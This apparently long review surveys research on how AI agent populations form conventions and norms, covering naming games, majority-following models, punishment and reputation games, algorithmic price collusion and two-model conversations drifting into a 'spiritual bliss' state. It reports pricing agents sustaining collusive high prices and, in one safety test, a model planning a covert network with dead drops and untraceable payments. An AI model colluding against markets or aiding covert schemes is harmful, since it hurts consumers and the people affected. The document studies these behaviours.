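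The time groups take to agree also shows that something faster than drift must be bringing large groups to agreement. In Tanaka's model, drift alone would take about a hundred times as many rounds to produce agreement among 1,000 agents as among 10. Flint and colleagues found that, beyond the smallest groups, the typical time grew only with the logarithm of group size, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of rounds.

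### Where an infinitely large group goes

In an infinitely large group, chance averages out completely and the starting point fixes the whole course of events. Physicists call this a mean-field treatment. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, one of the 1,365. Flint and colleagues write its rate of change as

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, because every interaction rewrites an agent's memory, and the second counts agents entering it. Agents in states *i* and *j* meet with frequency *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the agent in state *i* ends up with memory *k*. This probability comes from the table of the model's choices.

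Where departures and arrivals balance for every state, the population is at a fixed point and stops changing. Two fixed points matter most: every memory full of the strong word, and every memory full of the weak one. To find out whether a fixed point is stable, one alters a few memories on paper and calculates whether the disturbance dies out or grows. Three cases from the preprint's calculations illustrate the possibilities:

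| Model and pair | All on the weak word | All on the strong word | Large groups starting with empty memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, White / African | unstable | stable | settle on "African" |
| GPT-4o, White / African | stable | stable | settle on "African" |
| Llama, less / more | unstable | unstable | never fully agree |

In the Llama case with "White" and "African", only one of the two words is an attractor, so the result is expected. With GPT-4o, both words are attractors, but large groups still always choose "African" because a population with empty memories starts in that word's basin of attraction. Small groups start there too, but chance can move them into the other basin. In the third case, both states of full agreement repel the population, so it stays mixed and never settles.

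Anagnou and Salge require that a norm could have turned out differently, and conclude that the same kind of agreement may qualify in a small population but not in a large one. That conclusion seems premature for GPT-4o. A large group that began with everyone saying "White" would keep saying it, which is the sort of alternative Lewis asked for, even though groups that start with empty memories don't reach it. With Llama, "White" would not last. Repeated runs from empty memories give the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires starting populations from other states as well.

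### When every agent sees the whole group

The second paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026), studies agents with complete information and no memory. Half of the group started with the letter k and half with z. At each step, the program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one currently supported. The prompt called them "friends" and asked which letter the agent wanted to support. It offered no reward for agreeing and did not mention the agent's own current choice.

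Meaningful options would have biased the test, since models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". Models have slight preferences even between k and z, so the program kept swapping the two labels at random to cancel out any preference. The experiment therefore measures whether a group can agree when neither option has an advantage, not which option wins.

With 50 agents and an average of ten updates each, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed completely in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the balance of opinion,

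*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*

where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers supporting each option. An even split gives *m* = 0 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picks the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, sets how steep it is. At β = 0, the agent ignores the others and picks either option with equal probability. At very high β, the agent always joins the majority, however slim.

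The same formula appears in the Curie-Weiss model of magnets, where β is the inverse of temperature. In this model, each atom in a piece of iron is a tiny magnet that points up or down, and all the others pull on it equally. When the iron is hot, random jostling keeps the atoms from lining up, but when it is cold they do line up, even though neither direction is favoured.

### Why a majority grows or melts away

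Take a group split 60 to 40, so that *m* = 0.2. With β = 0.8, an agent picks the majority option 58 per cent of the time, which is less than the 60 per cent who already support it, and the majority shrinks. With β = 1.5 the figure is 65 per cent, and the majority grows. If everyone updates at once, the expected new balance is tanh(β*m*), and repeating the step gives:

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
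|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| β = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The balance stops changing when *m* = tanh(β*m*). For β = 0.8, the only solution is *m* = 0, an even split. For β = 1.5, the even split is still a solution, but any small majority grows towards one of two attractors, at about 0.86 and −0.86. The change happens at β = 1 because tanh(β*m*) is close to β*m* when *m* is small, so each update multiplies a slight majority by about β.

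A balance of 0.86 means that 93 per cent support one option, which is a strong majority but not full agreement. Group size matters because each agent has some chance of defecting, so larger groups have more defections. If everyone supports k and one agent chooses again, its chance of defecting to z is 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about 1 in 21 when β = 1.5. In a group of ten, a whole round often passes without a defection, but a group of 1,000 would have nearly 50 per round. A group can reach and hold agreement only if defections are rarer than about one per round, which requires *N*e^(−2β) < 1, or β > ½ ln *N*. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same condition through a fuller calculation of how far the balance fluctuates.

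The required majority force thus rises with group size, while the measured force mostly falls, because agents follow the majority less faithfully when the list is long. The critical group size is where the two lines cross:

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
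| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested | – |

Below a critical group size, the time a group takes to agree grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of agents. Above that size, the time grows exponentially, so in practice the group never agrees. When De Marzo and colleagues let disagreeing groups split by opinion, 150 Llama agents kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

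Counting ability does not explain why some models can reach consensus in larger groups than others. De Marzo and colleagues tested it by asking the models for the more frequent letter in a sequence, with no mention of friends or opinions. On sequences of 501 letters split no more unevenly than 60 to 40, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot reach consensus in a group of 20, while GPT-4 Turbo can in groups of up to about 1,000. Difficulty counting long lists may still contribute to why each model does worse in larger groups.

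Models with higher scores on a broad knowledge test had larger critical sizes, and De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that informal human groups hold together up to about 200 people. The comparison is loose because people in such groups maintain relationships, while these agents read a list of letters. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

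### How both results can hold

In both papers, some of the populations are made up of GPT-4o agents. These stop agreeing at around 80 agents in the majority game, but in the naming game all the simulated populations agreed, including those with 1,000 agents. The critical size therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model. An agent in the majority game has to read one line for every other member, whereas an agent in the naming game has at most five interactions to read, however large the group is.

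The amount of information also affects how complex the equations for each case must be. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) argues that a single average agent can represent a whole population when all agents react to the same group-wide quantity, with an error that shrinks as 1/√*N*. De Marzo's agents nearly meet this condition, so the equations need to track only one number, *m*. Flint's agents each have a private history, so the equations have to track all 1,365 possible histories.

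A later extension of the majority formula shows predictability and disagreement side by side. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, stopped cancelling out the models' preferences and added a term *h* for them:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

With β = 1.5 and a mild preference of *h* = 0.1, there are again two attractors, one with about 95 per cent of agents on the preferred option and one with about 12 per cent. The boundary between them is at 34 per cent. A group of ten that starts evenly split can fall below that boundary by chance. A group of 1,000 practically never does, so it almost always settles on the preferred side. However, the larger group is less able to agree completely, because at any moment nearly 50 of its members support the other option.

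If the preference is stronger than about 0.14 at this β, the second attractor disappears and every starting split leads to the preferred option. Both cases occurred in groups of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B. Groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to self-identification, but when 90 per cent of agents began on biological sex classification, virtually all runs stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups chose renewable energy from every starting split.

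### Newer models

The models in both main papers are old by late-2026 standards. Among De Marzo's original ten models, the most recent dated version is from June 2024, and Flint's four models include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The large network simulations by Passaro and colleagues reuse Flint's stored probabilities, so they do not show whether the finding holds for other models.

The majority formula has better support. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted it to nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two versions of Qwen3. They used 100 pairs of opinions, and the formula worked for almost all of the models. They also found that more capable models follow the majority more closely. This suggests that critical sizes have risen, although we can't determine a newer model's critical size from how closely it follows the majority in groups of 50.

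Naming games with newer models have mostly addressed another gap, which is that Flint's and De Marzo's groups each contained copies of a single model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models and found that the larger model tends to pull the others to its own label. When three models of similar size played together, the shares were not far from equal: Gemma 4 31B won 39 per cent of the time, Qwen 2.5 32B 36 per cent and Qwen 3.5 27B 25 per cent. A mixed population's choice may therefore depend on which models it contains as well as on how many agents it has.

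Group size does not always matter. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four-fifths of the agents were told to oppose a policy privately but to "fit in" during a group discussion. Between 55 and 65 per cent of GPT-4o-mini agents conformed, with no trend as groups grew from 10 to 40. The pressure to conform was already in each agent's prompt, and adding agents did not change it.

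## Rules sustained by reputation and punishment

In the naming game, a player that ignores the group's letter only loses points. Many useful rules are harder to sustain because an agent can gain by breaking them, as a person can by pushing into a queue. Such a rule lasts only if other agents punish offenders or refuse to help them. The agents may develop this enforcement themselves, or the researchers may have included it among the available moves.

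### A taboo on poisonous berries

The classic experiment predates language-model agents. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network starts by acting at random and shifts towards whatever earns reward. Each population had 12 agents with separate networks. Eight at a time played 1,000-step episodes in a small two-dimensional world full of coloured berries. Agents saw only the pixels around them and could move, turn or fire a "punishing beam".

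A berry is worth 4 points, but pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one starts to get only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one did the harm. The training also gives less weight to distant rewards. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, used a discount of 1 per cent per step in an earlier version, so a loss 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of its size.

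Some populations had no rules. Others had a taboo on pink berries, and a third set had a taboo on pink berries and on one harmless colour. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in the other agents' view, though not in its own. This mark determines what the beam does:

| Target | Agent that fires | Agent that is hit | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

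Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and the group then ended up earning more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The pointless second taboo raised earnings further, but only in the middle of training. Its advantage over a single taboo was significant in three of ten periods, and in two after correcting for ten comparisons.

The order in which agents learn explains this. They first stop firing at unmarked agents, then get better at hitting marked ones, and only then learn to leave taboo berries alone, because they can't learn from a taboo until breaking it is reliably punished. Agents have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately, but chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so the taboo on the harmless berry gives them extra practice at punishing.

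To check this, Köster and colleagues took agents from different stages of training, switched off their learning and put each in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to fire at a marked player and slower to approach the poisonous berry. In the 2020 version, some populations with one taboo also went back to punishing innocent agents, while those with two did not.

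The agents learned to enforce the rule, but the researchers chose the taboos, the program identified the offenders, and any agent that hit an offender earned 15 points. People who tell off a queue-jumper usually get nothing for it. Because the experiment rewards punishment, it does not address why anyone would take on the burden of enforcement. The 2020 version also states that the experiment does not show norms themselves emerging.

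### Refusing to help

Agents can also enforce a rule by withholding help. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with a donor game. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and are paired up in each of 12 rounds. One agent in each pair chooses how much to give, and its partner receives double that amount. Agents then switch roles and get new partners. They finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, and 10 if nobody gives.

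Each gift still leaves the donor poorer, and no pair meets twice, so the recipient cannot return the favour. Donors benefit from generosity only if third parties reward it, which theorists call indirect reciprocity. Donors therefore see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the person receiving that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The longer chain helps donors interpret small gifts. If A gave B almost nothing, A may be stingy or may be punishing B for being stingy to C. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain to one step, cooperation rose less in Claude populations.

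Before the first round, each agent writes itself a one-sentence strategy. After the game the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified versions. This goes on for ten generations. The table gives the opening gift in one randomly chosen strategy from the first and last generations, and the trend in each model's best run:

| Model | Opening gift, generation 1 | Opening gift, generation 10 | Change in average gift per generation |
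|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 62% | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "moderate" | "moderate" | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 6% | −1.65% |

Across five runs per model, only Claude's average resources increased over the generations. GPT-4o's declined in every run, and Gemini's rose at first in several runs and then fell sharply.

Vallinder and Hughes consider three reasons for the difference. Claude's opening gifts were larger, but not much larger than Gemini's. Its strategies may also have been better at penalising free-riders, so that generous agents survived, which happened in six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's. Finally, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If this drift was the main cause, cooperation would have risen even with survivors chosen at random.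 *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation* cannot rule this out, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites this limitation in explaining its own neutral condition.

The agents gave less to stingy recipients without being told to, which makes this a better case of emergent enforcement than the berries. However, the sample strategies from all three models already included this rule in the first generation, before any agent had met another. The idea came from training, prompted by a description of what donors would see. Later generations changed the details of the rule. The tenth-generation Claude strategy, for instance, had a separate formula for recipients who had given less than 24 per cent.

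### Five runs and a possible threshold

Cooperation took hold in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the first generation, against 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population starting below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. Cooperation and defection would then be two attractors, with the boundary between their basins just under 50 per cent.

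The evidence for this is weak. Even if first-generation gifts had no effect on the outcome, the two failures would have the lowest first-generation gifts one time in ten. The averages also cover a whole generation of play, so they partly measure how agents reacted to one another as well as how they began. A much better test would be to assign opening strategies on either side of the supposed boundary and repeat the experiment many times.

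Newer models do not clearly do better. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three other games that set private gain against the common good. When successful strategies spread by imitation, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three games. Groups of four partly avoided this in two. One likely reason is that small groups differ more from one another by chance, so some consist mostly of cooperators and do well enough for others to copy them.

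Reputation can also spread through gossip. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents play a donation game without repeat meetings and share public gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), summarising this result, reports that gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read it before deciding whether to give. The agents write the judgements themselves and share them through a channel that the researchers provide.

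### Paying to punish

Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version in which a donor could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.65 per cent, with little effect. Claude agents ended up somewhat richer than they had without the punishment option, but they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Twelve agents playing 12 rounds have 72 encounters, so this is about two punishments over ten generations and five runs, or four if we count the repeat game that each generation played. The threat alone may have helped, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, but Claude's runs varied so much that the improvement could also be luck.

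Punishment plays a larger role in public-goods games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the seven. An agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes, so it always earns more by keeping them. But if all contribute everything, each ends the round with 12 more tokens than if nobody had contributed.

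Before contributing, agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, one token could buy either a reward of one token for another member or a fine of three. This creates a second dilemma, since everyone benefits from enforcement but would rather someone else paid for it. The human figures come from an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in 2006:

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
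|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation, and o1-mini often wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. But o3-mini's contributions rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure is from a single run. Something besides the amount of reasoning must also affect how much a model contributes.

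The table also doesn't show whether sanctions did much to sustain cooperation. GPT-4o agents almost never punished, and none of them free-rode. They may have been responding to rewards, or they may contribute by default. Finding out requires running the same game with and without punishment.

Bin Tareaf gave small open-weight models a public goods game that can be played with or without fines. Four agents each had 20 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of them. An agent that kept all 20 was therefore 12 points better off than if it had contributed them. If each point spent on punishment fined an agent three points, the other three agents could cancel that gain by spending four points in total. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but none matched people's contributions by the end.

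Even cheap fines encourage contributions only if they fall on agents that contribute little. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models punished the wrong agents. Being punished in one round had almost no correlation with punishing in the next, so the models were not retaliating. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), by contrast, agents punished in every run, and final contributions were always higher than without punishment. They also stayed higher after the punishment stopped. These results suggest that the effect of punishment depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

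A designer may do better to make cheating impossible than to punish it. The agents then do not have to enforce anything. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. In the paper's own experiments, prevention also worked better than punishment.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

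Punishing offenders lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents have a reason to leave it to others. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed solving this with a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who let offenders off. His simulated players had two inherited traits, boldness (how readily they cheat) and vengefulness (how readily they punish). *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes how the rule against cheating collapsed in two of his five runs without a metanorm. Vengeful players first made cheating rare, but punishing still lowered their payoffs, so vengefulness died out and cheating returned. With a metanorm, every run ended with high vengefulness and little cheating.

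The metanorm has the same weakness as the norm it supports, since punishing agents who fail to punish also leaves the punisher worse off. Axelrod avoided this problem by using a single trait for both kinds of punishment. If the two can evolve separately, the willingness to punish non-punishers dwindles.

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, gave the game to groups of seven GPT-4 agents. An honest test result is worth about 50 points, and cheating adds 30. The agents then see who cheated and discuss the results. During the discussion, any agent can spend 20 points on a "punish" command that takes 90 points from its target, so a single punishment turns cheating into a loss. The prompt also assigns each agent a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness.

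In ten repetitions with bold and vengeful agents, some groups punished heavily and others not at all. In two, nearly everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, a rule about punishment. It works in the opposite direction to Axelrod's because it protects cheats from enforcement. The researchers supplied the punishment command and set both what agents gave up to use it and how vengeful they were, but the agents themselves turned the command against enforcers.

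When Horiguchi and colleagues replaced the numbered traits with short written personalities and let the successful ones spread, the share of cheats stayed high in one of five trials and quickly fell to zero in two others. The trials started with different personalities, so this shows that the outcome depends on the starting point, but not necessarily on the order of later events.

### Price wars without a punish command

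In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, simulated sellers appeared to respond to undercutting with price wars. This looked like a strong case of emergent enforcement because the pricing programs could only set prices, so they must have learned any retaliation. A new audit casts serious doubt on that case.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market. Each seller chooses among 15 prices and keeps a table of how profitable each has been, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The pairs settled at 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut its rival for a single round, the rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and in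 98 per cent of pairs both sellers then returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched off learning and tried other disturbances. Forcing a seller to *raise* its price set off the same drop and recovery in 960 pairs, although a higher price does the rival no harm. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible combinations of last prices led back to the same attractor, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance.

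The supposed threat also fails to make cheating unprofitable. A one-round undercut loses money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best possible plan against a partner's fixed strategy earns 17.5 per cent more on average. The sellers keep prices high because they never find that plan. They also have no general rule for punishing cheats. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different pairs, prices fell most of the way back to the competitive level. Each pair had learned a routine that worked only between those two sellers. This routine is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one seller could have gained by abandoning it.

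These sellers are much simpler than language models, which can plan in words and may have learned about price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues looked for such reasoning and checked whether agents respond to competitors' past prices as a punishment strategy would require. The audit suggests adding forced price rises and unfamiliar partners to those checks.

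Why prices stay high affects what regulators can do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion is harder when a seller has poor access to market data, because the seller cannot reliably detect undercutting and so cannot credibly threaten to punish it. This reasoning applies if the threat keeps prices high. If prices stay high only because neither seller has found a profitable way to deviate, weakening the threat would not by itself lower them. Separating sellers that learned together might lower them, at least until the sellers learn to coordinate again.

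## Where conversations between two models end up

Unlike the paired sellers, which were trying to make a profit and had adapted to each other during training, two chatbots in an open conversation have no payoff and no shared history. Their conversations still often end in recognisable ways. The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on pre-release tests published in May 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When testers connected two copies of the model, the conversation usually moved from philosophy to gratitude, then to spiritual language, and sometimes to near-silence. Anthropic called the end of this sequence a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

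### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The testers gave the copies minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom", and passed each one's replies to the other. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Much of the language resembled that of Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, though the copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

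Later accounts sometimes overstate how often the final stage occurs. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts it at about 100 per cent, and Ko and Geiping attach a figure of over 90 per cent to the whole sequence. Anthropic gave its 90 to 100 per cent for the talk about consciousness, and wrote only "most" for the spiritual themes. Its word and emoji counts, from 200 conversations of 30 turns, also suggest that fewer conversations reached the later stages:

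| Word or emoji | Conversations containing it | Average uses per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 96 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 54 |
| "dance" | 99% | 60 |
| "love" | 95% | 53 |
| Dizzy star | 65.5% | 30 |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13 |
| Om symbol | 32% | 11 |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15 |

Almost every conversation used the poetic vocabulary, but the most common emoji appeared in only about two-thirds of them. A few extreme conversations also inflate the averages. One contained 2,725 spiral emojis, about nine-tenths of the total across all 200 conversations.

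When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. The full sequence therefore depends on a test setup that keeps the conversation going.

Giving the model a task made the final, spiritual stage less common but did not prevent it. In automated safety tests, Anthropic assigned the model tasks or roles, including harmful ones, and about 13 per cent of these interactions reached the spiritual stage within 50 turns. In one, the model began by planning a covert network with dead drops and untraceable payments, and finished with short verses about a gateless gate. These cases are better evidence for an attractor than the free conversations, because they started on very different subjects. However, the percentages are hard to compare,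 because the safety tests gave the model more turns to reach that stage.

### How the end point changed in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude. The testers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, using various wordings of an instruction to act freely. They sorted the conversations by main topic and by how they ended. The table gives the shares that Anthropic singled out, plus one for Haiku 4.5's endings from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary that gives approximate values from the card's charts.

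| Model | Main topic | How conversations ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emoji (about 65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

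The bliss pattern disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, and emoji use also changed sharply. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview averaged 37, and Opus 4.5 averaged about one emoji every five conversations.

Mythos Preview stayed coherent for longer, but it had trouble stopping. In one conversation, the two copies questioned whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. They then kept exchanging emoji and goodbyes, promising each time that this one would be the last. Some conversations began with a small joint project, but it faded within a few turns. Anthropic observed this lack of direction in all the models when they had no outside goal.

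The 2025 and 2026 figures measure different things. For Opus 4, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation in the first set of tests, but consciousness was the main topic of only about 35 per cent in the second, according to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*. Similarly, the 32 per cent for Opus 4.1 is not evidence that the bliss pattern was already weakening, because the first system card did not sort conversations by their endings.

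Evidence on newer models is thinner. Anthropic's 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) have no section on conversations between copies. The September card does include a score for "spiritual behavior", meaning unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. Investigator models probed each model in more than 4,000 audits, and the scores barely differed between the models compared. The score measures how often a model shows this behavior when an investigator probes it, so it could stay low even if two copies left alone for 30 turns still fell into a loop.

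### Why the conversations drift

The models may be amplifying a small tendency. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to a game of Chinese whispers with an AI image generator, in which repeated copying turns a picture into a caricature. In a conversation, each model would reply slightly more warmly than its partner. If every reply were 10 per cent warmer than the one before, warmth would roughly double in 7 turns and grow more than seventeenfold in 30. That fits the conversations that stopped after seven turns, which had the gratitude but not the bliss. A slight majority grows in the same way when the majority force is above 1. Something must also make the warmth level off, because growth alone does not determine where a conversation ends.

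If amplification is right, the end point should depend on each model's small tendencies, and retraining should be able to move it. The later Claude models fit this prediction. A partner that returns no warmth should also stop the growth, but a test of Mythos Preview suggests that it doesn't always. Anthropic had a user repeatedly send the model "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model usually started some diversion, such as a serial story with a cast of animals, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user contributed almost nothing, so the model must have been building on its own earlier replies, which were still in its context.

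Ko and Geiping's debates provide evidence from other companies' models. Another language model scored each turn, and the tone changed considerably between the start and the end:

| Trait | Early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous turn (−1 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Appeal to logic over feeling (−1 to 1) | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| Hedging (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Share of rebuttal in the argument | 0.16 | 0.06 |

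The debates became friendlier and more emotional even though most participants were supposed to be opponents. But when two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their stance settled at a level typical of that model instead of growing more extreme. Conversations between models may therefore amplify tone much more than opinion.

A second explanation concerns the character that a chatbot plays. Ko and Geiping summarise *The void* (2025), an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, which argues that developers train models to play an assistant without properly defining who that assistant is, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. With no user and no task, an assistant has very little to discuss except its own nature. If this explanation is right, the copies should talk about themselves, and giving them a task should reduce the drift.

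Both predictions fit fairly well. The models discussed consciousness, uncertainty about their own experience, whether the exchange was a performance, and the conversation itself, which all concern the speakers or what they are doing. Opus 4 also reached the bliss state much less often when it had a task. Ko and Geiping cite related work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. However, a gap in the character does not explain why Opus 4 turned to gratitude and Sanskrit in particular, or why so many later conversations shrank to an emoji.

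The shrinking is easier to explain by repetition. A language model tends to continue whatever pattern is in its context, so each repetition makes another more likely. If this is right, long conversations should end in short, repetitive exchanges whatever they were about. Collapse into emoji was indeed the most common ending overall in Anthropic's April 2026 tests. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, because it repeated itself but still wrote full sentences.

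A simpler task shows the effect of repetition more clearly. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Ko and Geiping summarise, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The texts fell into two-step cycles. For example, "The meeting started late" might become "The meeting began late", then change back. Wang and colleagues attribute these cycles to next-word prediction reinforcing itself. The task involves no second speaker or question of identity, so a loop requires neither. Tacheny (2026) extended the analysis to prompts asking for the negation of a text, and found that the prompt's design strongly affected whether the results converged or kept varying.

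Conversations between two models do not always become repetitive within 20 turns. Ko and Geiping compared how widely a model's replies varied across topics at the start and end of conversations with a copy of itself. The variation fell for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 but rose for the other five models, so there was no general collapse.

The three explanations are compatible. In the Opus 4 sequence, an undefined character explains the turn to consciousness, amplification explains the growing warmth, and repetition explains the emoji and the silence. A more direct test would change one element at a time, for instance by rewriting every expression of thanks in neutral language before the other model receives it. If amplification drives the sequence, this change should make the spiritual stage rare.

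### Debates between different models

Anthropic's tests paired each model with itself, so they cannot show what happens when two models with different tendencies meet. Ko and Geiping studied this with debates on 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and the game Pokémon GO. Each debate lasted 20 turns, and all debates on a topic began with the same neutral statement. Ko and Geiping prompted one agent to believe the case in favour and the other to believe the case against. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play.

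The paper's abstract mentions seven models, but its methods section lists ten. The detailed self-play results cover eight, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, debated for only 10 turns because of its cost. Only the other seven also played against different models, and not in every combination. GPT-4.1 nano faced only GPT-4o mini, and the 17 mixed-play results cover 16 different pairs because the pair of Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 appears twice.

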